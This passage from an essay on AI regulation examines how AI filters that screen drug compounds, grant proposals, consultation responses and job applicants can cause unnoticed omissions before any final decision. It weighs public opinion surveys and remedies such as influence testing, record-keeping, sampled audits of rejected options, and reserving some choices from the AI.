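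In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) counted 249 instances of such influence in 100 news articles. They say they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs. The count could not show this, because 25 of the articles came from a collection researchers had compiled on regulation and capture. The judgements were also difficult. Two people coded each article separately, and they agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences.

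Neither study examined why rules concentrate on final decisions, and the cases offer only modest evidence that industry influence is the reason. Lenders and makers of hiring software have money and lobbyists too, but their products are on the EU's high-risk list. The EU postponed the duties for that list to December 2027, which helped companies whose AI affects decisions about people. In the humanities and transport cases, the government itself was using AI. Industry influence may well weaken or delay rules, but that is different from causing them to concentrate on final decisions.

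It could still have kept drug discovery off the agenda, though the evidence from actual decisions that Robert Dahl demanded would be hard to find. A more innocent explanation is also possible. Groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried about discrimination, pressed for stronger rules on hiring software, and lawmakers may have heard much less from people worried about discarded molecules.

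### Which uses of AI worry people

Lawmakers may be following public opinion. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. For hiring, 34% would let it assist without making the final decision. *License to build* (Parker, 2025) summarises British research that similarly found people want safeguards to ensure that AI is never the sole basis for a decision, which is close to the wording of Article 22.

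But the Rutgers survey also found that 45% to 54% of people, depending on the decision, wanted no AI in it at all. For hiring, that is more than the share who would accept AI as an assistant. Many people evidently object to AI well before the final call. (The sample came from an online panel that was not random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population.)

Some surveys ask about uses of AI that come before a final decision, usually in broad terms. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* and found that 66% thought AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines. Pew Research Center's *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities*, a chapter on the same survey, reports that 60% wanted AI to play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. CBS News' *poll analysis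 on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found some scepticism in March 2026 about the military using AI to analyse intelligence.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked about AI in science and technology as a whole. About 70% of respondents expected harmful unintended outcomes and 52% expected valuable ones, which means many expected both. None of these surveys reports a question about what an AI filter leaves out. Someone who approves of AI in "developing new medicines" may well imagine it finding a cure, and might answer differently if the question mentioned that the software would discard 98% of the candidates.

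People may also be unconcerned about a use of AI because they don't know about it. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that, in a survey of 3,513 UK adults in late 2024, 93% had heard of driverless cars but only 18% knew of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Even so, concern about the welfare use had risen from 44% to 59% in two years. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), on the same survey, notes that eligibility tools are less visible in public discussion than police facial recognition. AI that ranks molecules or hypotheses is probably even less visible, so the public's silence about it is poor evidence that people consent to its use.

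Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports what people thought of one use of AI ahead of decisions once they understood it. Nesta, a British research foundation, worked with the developers of Consult, the government's tool for sorting consultation responses, and held 18 sessions in which 144 people learned about the tool, discussed it and voted. At the end, 60% felt positive about it and 18% negative. Many were comfortable because Consult handles a small part of the process, people oversee it and it "doesn't make decisions".

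That is much the same reasoning as in the AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks. But the participants also wanted people to check more of the responses on sensitive and local issues, in case Consult missed critical information. So they did think of errors of omission when they had time to discuss the tool. Only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk, and 34% were not. The participants' views differed widely from the answers about "governing the country". This fits GovAI's review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI*, which found that support varies greatly with the task.

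### More scrutiny where AI has more influence

One remedy is to require more checks where an AI output carries more weight. The FDA's draft guidance already proposes this for evidence about drugs, with checks that depend on both the model's influence and the harm a wrong decision could do. Participants in the Nesta sessions similarly suggested that the "weightiness of the decision" should determine how many responses people check. At stages before the final decision, such a rule could exempt a chatbot that suggests a report title but require much more checking of a filter that removes 9,800 of 10,000 compounds.

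Someone has to measure the AI's influence, but the hiring examples showed that people's own accounts and the weights in a formula can both be misleading. A better method is to repeat the choice without the AI. Suppose an employer uses the AI rating to list 20 people to interview, then makes a second list using a recruiter's rating instead. If 15 of the 20 names change, the AI probably has a lot of influence, whatever its weight in the formula. But recruiters also disagree with each other, so the employer needs a third list from another recruiter. If the two recruiters' lists differ by 14 names, the AI has changed the result little more than a change of recruiter would. The test doesn't show which list is best.

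All this takes staff time, so an employer could do it only for a sample of vacancies. A more serious objection is that the people who rate the influence usually benefit from a low rating. New York's law, the closest to a trial of this idea outside medicine, leaves that judgement to employers, and few have published an audit. A company could also lower its rating without reducing the AI's influence, by adding a reviewer who approves everything. The FDA can reject a company's assessment because the company needs FDA approval, but researchers don't need anyone's approval for a shortlist of hypotheses.

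Omissions are also hard to assess. Under the FDA's method, assessors judge how much harm a wrong decision would do, but the harm from wrongly discarding a compound is almost always unknown. If they count only harm to people they can identify, they will rate nearly every omission as harmless.

### Records of what the AI did

Several people and organisations want better records. Ramzanali and Mullins warn about federal agencies that don't keep them, and Ascher has asked an agency for its prompts and outputs. In the Rutgers University survey, 76% of respondents also wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

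Britain's DSIT has a consultation tool, *Consult*, that is used before the final decision is made. Its public record lists a senior owner and an email address, so people at least know whom to ask about a particular consultation.

A detailed record can help much more, as Fox's spreadsheets helped the humanities grantees. A good record would include the question, the options the system rejected, any scores or reasons, and the name of the person who accepted the result. The rejected options matter most, because nobody can audit them later if they weren't kept. The US Department of Transportation's policy is to delete prompts and outputs after seven days, which can destroy this record unless staff file them in time.

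Storing 10,000 compound names with their scores costs almost nothing. Staff time costs more, especially if people must explain each use in writing. But the main weakness of records is that people may avoid creating them. The officials in the humanities case used an app that deleted messages automatically. Scientists also have a reason not to report using AI, because readers think less of manuscripts that disclose it. A rule could reduce this incentive by letting organisations keep the detailed record private until a court, regulator or auditor asks for it, though it wouldn't help much against someone determined to avoid leaving a record.

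### Testing what the AI rejected

An audit of discarded options checks directly for omissions. Moghaddam and Alipour recommend one for literature searches, in which experts list studies that the AI should find. Consult's first live test was a fuller audit because officials also read every response themselves. *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool* (Say, 2025) reports that the test covered six questions. At "la Caixa", people read every proposal that the software marks for removal, and Nature reported in 2025 that the scheme had run for three years.

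Reading everything is impossible when the discards are numerous or expensive to test. In the invented drug search, the AI discarded 9,800 of 10,000 compounds, and 60 of those would have worked. If the company tests n of the discards at random, the chance that it finds no working compound is about

(9,740 / 9,800)ⁿ

| Discards tested | Chance of finding none that work | Working compounds found on average |
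|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 0.6 |
| 300 | 16% | 1.8 |
| 490 | 5% | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 6.1 |

So the company needs about 490 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. (The formula allows the same compound to come up twice. Without repeats, 300 tests find nothing about 15% of the time, and 476 are enough for the 95% chance.)

If 300 tests find nothing, the discards could still contain almost 100 working compounds, more than twice the 40 the model found, so the result doesn't show that the model lost very little. Even an audit that finds working compounds gives only a rough answer. If three of the 490 compounds work, the best estimate is 60 among all the discards, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 175.

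The company originally tested 200 compounds, so the audit would more than triple its laboratory work. It could save money by testing only compounds that scored just below the cut-off. Suppose the 1,000 compounds closest to the cut-off include 30 of the 60 that were lost. Testing about 100 of those 1,000 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But this would miss any good compounds that the model scored very low, which may be the most unusual ones. A sensible audit would take most of its sample from just below the cut-off and some from the lower-scoring compounds.

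Companies could also share the testing. If ten of them used similar models and each tested 49 randomly chosen discards, together they would have the 490 tests, and each would do only about a quarter more work than before. They would have to trust somebody with the results, because they keep their shortlists secret.

If the model is any good, the company would find more drugs by spending the money on the next 490 compounds in the ranking. That is a strong reason not to make every company do an audit for every search. The argument is weaker over many searches, because a company that learns what kind of molecule its model misses can correct the model instead of repeating the mistake by always testing the top of the list.

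### Ideas whose value nobody can test

A laboratory can test fairly quickly whether a compound blocks a protein, but finding out whether a research proposal was good may take ten years and is possible only if someone funds the work. The "la Caixa" programme offers three-year grants of up to €1 million, according to Nature. Suppose one in 100 rejected proposals would have led to a major discovery. If the foundation funded ten rejected proposals to test its filter, the chance of including at least one such proposal would be under 10%. Funding 100 would raise the chance to about 63%, but could cost €100 million, almost as much as the €105 million the foundation planned to distribute for research in 2025.

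Even then the result would be hard to interpret. A good idea can fail because the experiment was done badly, and a discovery may become important only when somebody combines it with another one. Public policy can be even harder to judge because there may be nothing to compare it with. If the Department of Transportation adopts 90-day brake inspections for every railway, nobody can observe what would have happened with 30-day inspections.

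Specialists can review rejected ideas without knowing which ones the AI rejected. This is much cheaper, but it measures only whether they agree with the AI. If the AI learned from proposals that similar specialists had approved, both may undervalue the same unusual ideas.

Auditors can also compare the rejected proposals with all the proposals submitted. If 20% of all proposals concern rare diseases but 60% of the rejected ones do, someone should find out why. Perhaps those proposals were weaker, or perhaps the algorithm was trained on few successful proposals of that kind. The comparison needs no outcome data, but like New York's impact ratios, it can show only a pattern and can't identify a good proposal that the filter rejected.

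### Keeping some choices independent of AI

Where audits are weak, it makes more sense to let some options bypass the filter. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Harder, better, faster, stronger* gives a reason to do so in public policy: AI favours information that can be counted. A care organisation may record how many visits a vulnerable patient receives but know little about whether the patient feels safe and respected. A filter that uses only the number of visits will miss problems that a nurse could describe.

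In the drug search, the company could reserve 20 of its 200 tests for compounds that chemists choose without seeing the AI's scores. At the AI's success rate of 20%, those 20 tests would otherwise have found four working compounds. If the chemists succeed 5% of the time, they will find one, so the company gives up about three. In return, it may find a type of molecule that the AI always rejects. If ten companies do this and their chemists have different ideas, they are also less likely to all overlook the same compound.

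Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial with some of these features. The organisation tested AI in the first round of shortlisting for research funding, let applicants opt out and had people review the results. The opt-out protects applicants who distrust AI, but it is a poor way to compare the AI with people, since those who opt out may have different kinds of projects.

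Random selection would allow a fairer comparison. "La Caixa" could send one proposal in ten straight to specialists, whether or not its algorithms had flagged it. In the round with 714 proposals, that would be about 71, including about 12 flagged ones. The two reviewers would probably have sent four or five of those 12 to specialists anyway, so specialists would have only about eight extra proposals to read. But it would take many rounds to learn much, because only about one in 19 proposals wins funding even among those that specialists normally see.

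Some funders already use lotteries for other reasons. The British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council have drawn lots among proposals that reviewers considered good enough to fund. A lottery prevents reviewers' preferences from deciding between similar proposals, but it can't bring back one that reviewers have already rejected.

Working without AI does not guarantee good choices. People have their own prejudices and fashions, and AI can still influence them indirectly, as when a chemist who never opens the company's AI tool reads papers by scientists who used one. Fairness is the hardest objection to answer. A company can accept wasting 20 laboratory tests, but a benefits office would struggle to defend sending one claimant in ten through a process it believed to be worse. This remedy therefore suits choices about molecules, hypotheses and perhaps grants much better than decisions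 about people's basic rights or income.

### The case against upstream rules

Birhane and colleagues found the claim that regulation stifles innovation in 16% of the articles they studied, and they treat it as a narrative that helps to justify capture. But the claim can serve an industry's interests and still be right. Research on neglected proteins grew after DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions. If the law had first required DeepMind to show which lines of research the release would put at a disadvantage, nobody could have answered reliably, and biologists might have waited years for the data. Delay can also cause omissions, because some projects never start.

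Broad rules would also cover many trivial uses, since almost any web search or chatbot answer changes the options someone considers. Suppose each of the Department of Transportation's roughly 53,000 employees used AI once a day and spent five minutes recording it. That would take about 4,400 hours a day, the work of about 550 full-time employees. The department would do better to keep detailed records for a few safety rules, where a missing option could lead to deaths. Any duty that applies before the final decision needs a threshold like this, although a threshold brings back the problem of who decides which uses fall below it.

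Certifying upstream tools could weaken the responsibility of the officials who use them. Judge McMahon held the government responsible for the answers that Fox had adopted from ChatGPT. If a federal office had certified ChatGPT for sorting grants, Fox could have argued that he had relied on an approved tool. Officials might also read less of what a certified tool produces. These are good reasons not to certify such tools, but they apply much less to records and audits, which give the person who decides more to answer for. The SCHUFA ruling made a scoring company answerable for its score without freeing the bank from its own duties.

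Finally, rules that cover only AI could favour worse filters. If a company has to audit 490 discards after using a model, but none after a chemist picks 200 compounds by instinct, it has a reason to go back to instinct, even if the model finds many more drugs. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the same duty to every filter that rejects many options, but they would then also be regulating every recruiter who skims a pile of CVs and every editor who turns down a paper after reading the abstract.
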